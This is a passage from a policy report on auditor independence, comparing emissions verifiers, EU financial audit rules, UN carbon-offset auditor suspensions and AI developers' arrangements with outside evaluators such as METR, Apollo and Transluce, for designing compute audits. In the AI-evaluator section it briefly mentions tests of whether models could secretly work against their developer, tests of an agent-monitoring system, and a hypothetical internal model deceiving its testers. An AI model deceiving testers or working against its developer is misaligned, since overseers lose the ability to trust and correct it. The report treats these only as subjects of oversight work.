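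Repeat checks require less upheaval. Accreditation bodies already read samples of files and watch verifiers at work, but an auditor who knows she is being watched will be more careful than usual. Under the Gujarat method, a second team would redo part of a finished verification without warning the first firm. Europe could add this while operators kept paying their own verifiers. It would show how much leniency there was, but by the reasoning of Duflo and colleagues it would help less than the full package, because operators would still reward leniency.

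### Repeating a compute audit

The Gujarat limits resemble compute thresholds more closely than the EU's carbon price does. A plant had to stay under a limit, and auditors reported figures just below it. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer whose model used 1.04 × 10²⁵ has a similar reason to want an audited figure of 9.8 × 10²⁴.

A regulator could look for clusters of reported figures just below the 10²⁵ threshold, but a dozen developers produce too few reports for a pattern to stand out. A cluster also wouldn't prove misreporting, because developers can stay below the threshold honestly by training on less data. In Gujarat, it took repeat measurements to show that the clustered figures were false.

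Repeating a measurement should be easier for compute than for emissions. Smoke disperses, so the engineering colleges in Gujarat had to arrive within days and allow for changes at the plant. If developers had to preserve job logs, bills and chip inventories, a second auditor could recalculate a training run's compute from the same evidence a year later. The first auditor could not then attribute a difference to changed conditions.

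The 20 percent rate would be far too low for compute auditing, though. An audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 plants. If each plant had an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat check, a team with 15 plants would have about a 3.5 percent chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding them all. A compute auditor with one client would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a check in any year, and about an even chance of avoiding one for three years. With so few audits, a regulator could repeat all of them. If twelve audits cost $200,000 each and a repeat costs half as much, repeating every audit would add $1.2 million a year and bring the total to $300,000 per developer.

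Central payment would be simple to arrange at that scale, and the cost would be small for most large developers. Random assignment would be harder, because the regulator might have only two or three auditors to draw from after excluding those with conflicts. Even a draw between two would prevent a developer from choosing the more lenient one, but each developer would repeatedly face the same few auditors.

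Paying auditors for accuracy is the part least suited to compute auditing. In Gujarat, the colleges took readings with their own instruments, independently of the auditor and the plant. A compute auditor and the team repeating its check would both depend on the developer's records. If these omitted a training run on rented chips abroad, the two could agree on a figure that was too low, and a bonus for agreement would reward both for missing the run. The repeat check would work better if the second team also had evidence that the developer did not supply, such as billing records obtained directly from cloud companies.

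## When few auditors exist: the four large accounting firms and UN carbon projects

A regulator needs several auditors to choose from if it wants to assign them by lot or replace one it has banned for bad work. In practice, the largest listed companies can choose from only four accounting firms, and the UN's carbon-offset scheme relied on a handful of project auditors in the late 2000s. Regulators in both markets found that strict rules and harsh penalties could leave clients with hardly anyone to hire.

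### The EU's rules for financial auditors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) governs the auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Its preamble identifies a problem also found in emissions trading, "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor". The regulation keeps that system but restricts it in several ways.

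An audit firm may audit a company for up to ten years. After that, neither the firm nor any member of its network in the EU may audit the company for four years. Countries can shorten the ten-year limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company holds a public tender or 24 if it appoints a second firm to share the audit. The national regulator may add two more years in exceptional cases, so a firm could stay for 26 years, compared with six in California.

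Key audit partners, the individuals in charge of an audit, must stop working on a client's audit after seven years and stay off it for three. The firm must also rotate its other senior staff gradually, which EU emissions verifiers need not do. When a client changes firms, the old firm must give the new one access to relevant information and to its detailed reports from earlier years, a right that new verifiers in California don't have.

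The regulation bars the auditor and its network from selling the client many services, including bookkeeping, payroll, most tax work, valuations, internal audit and any work that involves making management decisions. The ban runs from the start of the period under audit until the auditor issues its report. It starts a year earlier for designing financial controls or accounting software. (The original text applied the extra year to legal services, but a correction in June 2014 changed the cross-reference.) Countries may permit some tax and valuation work that has no material effect on the accounts.

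The auditor may sell other services with approval from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit on behalf of the board. After three years in a row of such sales, fees for these services are capped at 70 percent of the average audit fee over the last three years. If a company paid €10 million, €11 million and €12 million for its audits, the average is €11 million and the auditor may earn at most €7.7 million from other work. Services that the law requires don't count toward the cap. The regulation also forbids audit fees that depend on the result.

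A separate test addresses dependence on one client. If a public-interest client has supplied more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees in each of the last three years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to its independence. The committee considers whether another auditor should review the work before the firm issues its report. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the firm may keep auditing the client for up to two more years.

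The 15 percent test mostly affects small firms. A client that pays €40 million supplies only 4 percent of the income of a firm with €1 billion in fees. A firm with €20 million in fees would fail the test with a client that pays €4 million, which is 20 percent of its income. Regulators would like firms of this size to win large clients, but one such client could push them over the limit.

Both the cap and the 15 percent test also rely on the client's own directors. In a survey of about 900 audit committees in the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024), only around a third reviewed the company's calculation under the 70 percent cap. Committees involved in approving other services withheld approval in 2 percent of cases. This may be because auditors rarely propose anything objectionable, but 12 percent of committees did not examine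 the services that the auditor had provided.

These rules have changed little since 2014. The Commission held a consultation in April 2026, but it concerned how national regulators supervise audit firms, according to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* (2026).

### Four firms for the largest companies

The EU and Norway had 22,427 registered audit firms in 2021, and 1,008 of them audited public-interest entities. The European Commission reported that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) carried out 59 percent of those audits and earned 86 percent of the revenue from them. These shares were down from 70 and 92 percent in 2018, partly because the UK had left the EU.

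The UK has more recent figures. In 2024, the Big Four audited 87 percent of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market, and collected 98 percent of the audit fees, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. Across all public-interest entities, including those in the FTSE 350, smaller firms raised their share of audits from 22 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2024. But all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

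The large firms seem content to give up smaller clients. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) reports that they lost more than half of their UK-listed clients over 20 years, while the total market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. The number of registered firms is therefore a poor measure of how much choice a large company has. A group with subsidiaries in 30 countries needs an auditor with staff in most of them, and few networks are that big.

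### How four firms become one

Suppose a listed cement group needs a new auditor for its 2028 accounts, and only the Big Four, firms A to D, are large enough. Firm A has audited the group for 20 years and must leave. Firm B runs the payroll for the group's plants in France and Spain. Firm C is installing the group's accounting software and will finish in March 2027, which leaves only firm D free to take the audit.

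If the group moves the payroll contract to another company before January 2028, firm B can compete with firm D. Firm C is ineligible whatever the group does, because its software work falls in the year before the audited period. The ban would have ended by 2029, but firm C would still be auditing figures that its own system produced.

Conflicts like these are common because auditing is the smaller part of these firms' business. Firms that audit public-interest entities earn on average 67 percent of their revenue from other services, according to the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025). The FRC advises companies not to let purchases of other services from these firms limit their choice of auditor.

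When firm D is the only candidate, it can charge the group more. The effect on independence is less obvious, because an auditor the client can't replace has less to fear from writing a harsh report but also less reason to do careful work.

The regulation requires tenders to widen the choice of auditors. The audit committee must run a selection procedure and recommend at least two candidates, with reasons for preferring one. It must not exclude firms that earn less than 15 percent of the audit fees paid by the country's public-interest entities. Because the cement group needs two candidates, it has good reason to end firm B's payroll contract in time for the firm to be one of them.

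In practice, many tenders remain closed to smaller firms. In the European Commission's survey, 35 percent of committees gave no specific thought to the rule on including them. Only 13 percent of companies made the tender documents public. The rest sent them to selected firms, and in a quarter of those cases only to the Big Four.

Joint audits are the other remedy. Two firms divide the work and sign one report, so a smaller firm can gain experience with a large client while a larger one covers the distant subsidiaries. In 2021, 16 percent of public-interest audits were joint, but 87 percent of those joint audits were in France. A joint audit would help the cement group only if the second firm came from outside the Big Four, because if firms A and B shared the audit, the group would have two fewer candidates at the next tender.

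Thomadakis (2025) found in *A decade of EU audit reform* that a few large firms still dominate the market. Rotation moves large clients among the four largest firms, and tenders and joint audits have done little to enlarge that group.

### Whether a new firm does better audits

A new audit firm has no past mistakes to defend, but it doesn't know the company. Of the audit committees in the European Commission's survey that had changed auditor, 51 percent said it was too early to judge the effect of rotation or had made no assessment, 22 percent called the effect neutral, and 12 percent called it positive.

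Italy has the longest record, having required audit firms to rotate since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Mara Cameran and colleagues, 2015) found that new firms worked 17 percent more hours than usual in their first year and charged 16 percent less. The firms later raised their fees by more than the discount. Companies' reported earnings were also of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years.

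Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, supports rotation. Italian auditors could serve three terms of three years, so they had no hope of renewal after the third. Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors took a more cautious view of their clients' accounts in the third term. This is consistent with the hope of renewal making auditors lenient. But auditors also know the client best by then, which could explain some of the difference.

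Spanish lawmakers introduced mandatory audit firm rotation and then repealed it. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2009), Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues compared how often auditors warned that a financially troubled company might not survive, a finding clients most want to avoid, while the rule was in place and after its repeal. They found no evidence that the rule had made such warnings more likely.

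The evidence for rotating individuals is somewhat better. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors of Chinese companies corrected their clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Departing partners presumably expected a colleague to review their files, which the new partners then did.

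None of these studies observes the true accounts, so they rely on indirect signs of audit quality such as corrections and warnings, whereas the Gujarat study had a second measurement of the same chimney. Still, the results suggest that changing the firm costs more than changing the lead auditor and has a less certain benefit. Where only two or three firms are qualified, the EU's limit on lead auditors looks like a better starting point than California's limit on firms.

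### Arthur Andersen

Until 2002 there were five large accounting firms. The fifth, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Given those audit fees, the EU's later cap would have limited fees for other services to $17.5 million.

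The 15 percent test would not have flagged Andersen's dependence on Enron, which supplied less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge, whose career depended on keeping it. A test of dependence should therefore also measure how much the office and the people who do the audit depend on the client.

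Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company. Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Clients were already leaving by then. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August, and most of its 85,000 employees worldwide either followed their clients to rival firms or had to find other jobs. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

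More than 2,000 American public companies had to find a new auditor within months, and most large ones went to the remaining four firms. If one of those four failed today, the cement group in the example might have no eligible auditor. This makes it hard to credibly threaten a large firm with closure. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many people feared at the time that only three large firms would be left, and this probably influenced the prosecutors.

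Regulators have since looked for penalties that hurt a firm without destroying it. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator banned EY from taking on new public-interest audit clients for two years over its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion that did not exist. EY could keep its existing clients, so no company lost its auditor because of the penalty. The UN had tried a similar approach with its project auditors about 15 years earlier.

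### The UN suspends its largest project auditors

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which richer countries and their companies could buy to meet their targets. An accredited auditor had to validate each project before the UN registered it, and the project's emission cuts had to be verified before the UN issued credits. The project's developers chose and paid the auditors.

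The CDM's Executive Board accredited the auditors and could suspend them. Between November 2008 and March 2010, it acted against four, including the two largest.

| Auditor | Suspended | Suspension lifted | Estimates of market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV (Norway) | 28 November 2008 | February 2009 | A third of projects submitted, or nearly half of those registered |
| SGS UK | 11 September 2009 | December 2009 | 35 percent of verified emission cuts, or almost half |
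| TÜV SÜD (Germany) | 26 March 2010 | July 2010 | No comparable estimate |
| Korea Energy Management Corporation (partial suspension) | 26 March 2010 | July 2010 | No comparable estimate |

The estimates for DNV differ partly because they measure different things. SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009) counts registered projects, while *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*, from the campaign group International Rivers, counts projects submitted for approval. For SGS, the lower figure is probably more reliable because it comes from UN data, cited in Reuters' *UN panel rejects China windfarms lifts suspension*. Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009) gives no source for "almost half".

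The board suspended DNV after a spot check of its operations found five rule breaches. In one, according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, DNV had assigned staff who lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the projects.

The trouble at SGS began when the auditor asked the CDM Executive Board to approve a departure from the monitoring rules for one project, and the request contradicted information it had sent earlier. A spot check of its office in Camberley, England, then found six failings, described in the board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions* (2009). For two projects, SGS had no evidence that an independent reviewer had checked changes to the monitoring plan. Its reviewers overlooked problems in the draft reports they checked. It had also approved staff as competent in a technical area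 on anecdotal evidence, mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits.

These are failures of competence and internal review. The board did not accuse SGS of favouring a client, and it did not think the contradictory information had affected the number of credits already issued. A ban on consultancy or a limit on years of service would not have prevented these failures. An independent reviewer is supposed to catch such errors, but SGS's reviewers were also at fault.

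TÜV SÜD's case comes closer to bias. It had approved projects despite doubting whether they needed money from credits to go ahead, according to International Rivers' *Outcomes of CDM Executive Board Meeting*. Projects that would have gone ahead anyway should earn no credits, so those doubts were a strong reason to refuse them. The Korean auditor had still not fully adopted the UN's manual for auditors after many opportunities, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the suspension*.

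### What happened to the waiting projects

The CDM Executive Board tried to limit the damage to clients. Under its *Forty-fourth meeting Report* (2008), DNV could answer questions about requests it had already submitted and continue most work under existing contracts, but it couldn't submit new requests to register projects or issue credits. SGS faced nearly the same restrictions, and the board gave each firm six months to correct its failings.

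A suspended auditor could therefore finish checking a project but could not use the result. If SGS had completed an audit in October 2009 for a wind farm due 50,000 credits, the owner would have had to wait until December before it could request them. At about €12 each, the credits would have been worth some €600,000. Hiring another auditor would have meant paying for much of the work again.

SGS's suspension also worsened an existing shortage of credits, according to the trade-press article *SGS UK suspension prompts CantorCO2e auction*. A broker took advantage of the shortage to auction 333,067 credits from two biomass projects in Chile at €12.02 each. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* reported that in March 2010, after both large firms had returned to work, analysts still thought the market had not felt the full effect on supply.

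The UN's accreditation experts saw the harm to waiting projects as "inevitable". The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) noted that in late 2008 some sectors had three or fewer accredited auditors. The shortage had caused long delays and might have made some developers break contracts to deliver credits. By September 2009, the UN had accredited 27 auditors, and the panel thought the system could now lose one or two without leaving any sector short.

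To protect clients, the panel also suggested that contracts require insurance against a suspension, or that the board hire a second auditor to take over unfinished work. The panel recommended limiting suspensions to particular offices or activities, and using other penalties where possible.

The suspensions were short and had mixed results. The board kept watch on SGS after its return and ordered a check of TÜV SÜD within three months. At the meeting that reinstated DNV, the board rejected five projects, all of which DNV had audited. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (2010) rated the main auditors from D for the best firm to F for the worst. SGS's score had risen since May 2009, while DNV's had fallen. Carbon Market Watch campaigns for stricter carbon markets, but its conclusion that the auditors' work had not improved overall is consistent with the board's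 decision to suspend two more auditors.

### Whether offset developers should choose their auditors

Carbon offsets now come mainly from private registries, which still let developers hire the auditor, as the CDM did. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in Science in 2025, Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argue that auditing can't make offsets trustworthy under this arrangement. An auditor who depends on developers for work may resolve doubts in their favour without noticing. Auditors have approved many projects that researchers later found to have exaggerated their emission cuts.

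One reply is that the auditors often applied the rules correctly, but the rules were bad. An auditor checks a forest project against a method the registry has approved. If the method lets the developer choose a pessimistic forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project, the developer can claim too many credits without breaking a rule. In a 2023 assessment of forest projects, Barbara Haya and colleagues found that this flexibility was a major cause of excessive credits. Paying the auditor differently would not fix this. But flexible methods leave more to the auditor's judgement, so an auditor's wish to please the client can have a larger effect.

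The CDM Accreditation Panel considered having the board, rather than developers, hire the auditors. It accepted that this would remove the temptation to please developers, but recommended against it for practical reasons. Auditors could not predict their workload, and the board might choose one that was too busy or had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Developers and auditors would dispute the assignments. If an incompetent auditor caused the board to reject a project, the developer might also hold the board liable.

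Most of these objections seem manageable. Auditors could report their capacity and conflicts before an assignment, as California verifiers already report their conflicts to the regulator. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors randomly, and the system kept working. Liability is a more serious obstacle, because a board that chooses the auditor takes on some responsibility for the choice.

The panel did recommend a stricter ban on other services. Under its proposal, if an auditor or a related company had provided a client with any service other than independent assessment, testing or calibration, the auditor could not check any of that client's projects. This goes further than the EU's rule for emissions verifiers, which would let a firm verify a plant's emissions after advising it on noise. The panel rejected a ban on all consultancy, including for clients a firm did not audit, because it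 would have driven experienced firms out of the market.

### More clients than auditors

Both markets had few auditors but many clients. The CDM had 1,809 registered projects in September 2009, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-ninth meeting Report* (2009), or 67 for each of its 27 accredited auditors. The Big Four audit about 76 companies each in the FTSE 350 alone. An auditor in either market could lose a client over a harsh report and stay in business. A compute auditor would have perhaps a dozen or two developers to audit, so losing one would hurt it much more. If it had no other income and its clients paid equal fees, it would need at least seven of them to keep each one's share of its income below the EU's 15 percent limit.

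The closure of a compute auditor would be easier to handle in one respect, because it would have few clients. Andersen's rivals had to absorb more than 2,000 public companies, whereas a failed compute auditor might leave three or four audits unfinished. Another firm could probably find the staff time to finish them, but it might not have anyone who understood those developers' systems or who was free of conflicts with them. The most useful precaution would therefore be to keep the failed firm's files and let its staff move to the replacement.

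## How AI developers' outside evaluators are chosen, paid and contracted

Several outside organisations already study leading AI developers' unreleased models and internal records to test whether the models are dangerous and whether the developers' precautions work. If a law required compute audits, these organisations would be obvious candidates to do them. So far, developers have chosen their own evaluators and negotiated terms with them, much as a cement works chooses its emissions verifier, though some evaluators refuse payment from developers.

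### How many developers and evaluators there are

For this count, a developer is a company that has trained at least one model above a legal compute threshold, according to its own figures or a reasonable outside estimate. Sister companies count as one developer. Meta's compute, for example, is easy to calculate because the company disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many developers publish neither number, so the totals are approximate.

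Five developers have probably passed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and several Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, have probably passed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring the total above that threshold to between 12 and 20.

An evaluator counts here if a developer has given it access to unreleased models or internal records since late 2025. Nine bodies meet this test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Redwood Research sent an employee to OpenAI for three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*. The British and American government institutes also work with OpenAI, according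 to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

| Evaluator | Developer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI | Risk assessments at Anthropic; a search for misbehaviour in one large training run at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
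| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and their safeguards |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Model evaluation, with a specialism in biological risks |
| Redwood Research | OpenAI | A three-week test, with METR, of the system that monitors AI agents |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several | Tests of models before release |
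| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Several | Tests of models before release |

A looser rule would include firms such as Irregular, which tested GPT-5's hacking abilities. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was only in early talks with Anthropic in October.

There are nine evaluators for 12 to 20 developers, and most of the nine are small or specialised. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website, and six of them work at Anthropic. Sending six people to each of the five largest developers would take 30, more than METR's entire listed technical staff.

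Developers may also limit how many clients an evaluator can have. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing evaluation terms with outside groups, including a possible ban on reviewers working at two developers at once, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Emissions verifiers, by contrast, routinely check competing cement works. A ban would protect secrets, but if it applied to organisations and not just individuals, METR would have to stop working with either Anthropic or OpenAI.

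### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and suggested METR as an example. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. A month later, six METR staff had company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

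Anthropic itself chose METR. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should be experts in testing advanced models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR does not accept money from AI companies, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for fees.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, so it reads them before the public does. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether the findings depend on it. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work.

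The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This suggests that METR was willing to publish a finding its host might not have liked.

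The redactions were broader than the announcement implied. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check how it had reached them.

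A verification report in the EU also leaves out most of the evidence, but the accreditation body can read the verifier's full file. METR has no accreditation body to review its files. A compute audit report would also have to leave out evidence, because Anthropic says it can't share compute and training information publicly. The auditor could still publish whether total compute was above the threshold, and a regulator could read the rest.

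No law requires Anthropic to let METR in, so the company can presumably end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by SE Gyges, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The article predates the October announcement, but Anthropic's promise not to veto reports does not give METR a right to stay. METR has some protection because expelling it after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic. It would be easier for Anthropic to answer requests slowly or let fewer people in.

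### OpenAI and its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more limited. Each of the four assessors has its own project and gets access to what OpenAI thinks that project needs, such as source code, training data or saved versions of a model. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

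Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, whereas a verifier under the EU rules picks its own team. Some vetting is reasonable when evaluators will see valuable secrets, but it could also let a developer keep out its toughest critics.

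Transluce's team gets six weeks of access to OpenAI from early December, though Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The team can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of OpenAI's safety tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

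Transluce takes no fee for this work, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an internal model deceived its testers in 30 percent of trials and the released model did so in 2 percent, the public would learn only the second number. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

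Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

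Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised this in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

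A rule like this would be a serious problem for a compute auditor, because the engineer who remembers an abandoned training run may not be on the list, and the auditor would have no reason to ask for her by name.

The new terms are still better than some of OpenAI's earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from contracts that required its written approval before an assessor published anything. The contract terms were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely explain how much control the company had. Apollo and Transluce can now explain this. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

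Because the pilots last only six weeks or four months, OpenAI can let one end rather than dismiss an assessor it dislikes. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has to write, and perhaps publish, a report on OpenAI while hoping that the company will invite it back. Emissions verifiers are in the same position every spring. Transluce has less at stake financially because it takes no fee, but it needs access to do this kind of work.

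### Who funds the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. According to METR, it turns down money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses a large amount of free access to their models, which helps with both its own research and its assessments. If a developer withdrew this access, METR's work would be harder, though METR would not go bankrupt.

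The ban on donations mentions employees but not investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt also invested in it. They may have sold or given away their shares since then. Tallinn has long warned about the dangers of AI, so he seems unlikely to press for a lenient report. A conflict-of-interest form should still cover such ties, because the next donor might have different motives.

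METR also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Copying the AVR's rule on independence from the authority word for word could bar METR from auditing compute under the AI Act while it held the advisory contract. Excluding METR would be out of proportion to the small risk, and a regulator could instead keep the METR staff who advise it off the audit.

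METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. California's emissions regulator would ask about most of these ties before allowing an audit to start.

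Apollo Research has also published a conflict-of-interest policy, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo offers a monitoring product, Watcher, while it assesses whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against the company. A finding that the safeguards are weak could help create demand for Watcher. If OpenAI bought Watcher, Apollo would be reviewing its own product in its next assessment.

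Goodfire, a company, has the most complicated ties of the four. It will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, and its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Anthropic was an early investor in Goodfire. If Goodfire audited OpenAI's compute, it could have a reason to be lenient because OpenAI is a client and possible buyer, and a reason to be harsh because Anthropic, a shareholder, competes with OpenAI, and the two motives would not reliably cancel out.

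Anthropic pays Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. When it announced the deal, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

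If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, it would pay $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, far below the 15 percent limit in the EU's test for financial auditors. But $200 million could be most of Faculty's income, and Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron in the same way. Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with AI developers.

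### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI is not among the nine evaluators, but it is an obvious candidate for compute audits because its estimates of training compute are widely used. It is also an example of a respected non-profit that disclosed a conflict of interest too late.

In November 2024, Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in an updated version of its paper the same day.

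The dispute began in January 2025, when it emerged that some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding some back from OpenAI as a check.

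None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version on a different set of problems. The timing caused the damage, because people who had trusted the benchmark as independent had to reconsider a result they had already seen, and the mathematicians could no longer decide whether to take part.

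For a compute audit, the remedy would be to disclose funding and access publicly before the work starts and to bar any contract from keeping them secret. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists the organisation's work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, and Epoch promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. *Funders* also discloses that Epoch holds some chip and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch would probably have to sell those shares before auditing developers.

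The second is dependence on one donor. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $48 million, roughly 95 percent of the listed donations whose size is public. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic. This dependence is less worrying than having a client who pays 95 percent of the fees, because a donor loses nothing directly when Epoch publishes an awkward compute estimate. But if the donor left, Epoch would need new income quickly, and developers could easily supply it.

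### Whether anyone has checked a developer's compute

No outside body appears to have published a check of a developer's training compute against its internal records. Epoch's estimates rely mainly on public information, such as the size of a model or the number of chips a company is known to own. They help spot implausible claims, but the estimate for a secretive developer can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

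METR has probably come closest to a compute audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it unreleased models and private information about how they used AI and how quickly it was improving. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, an approach that would also suit a compute audit. At Anthropic, it saw extensive internal data while studying how much AI was speeding up research. That data may have included compute figures, since computing power affects the pace of research. But METR's task was to assess risk, not to trace such figures back to job logs and electricity bills.

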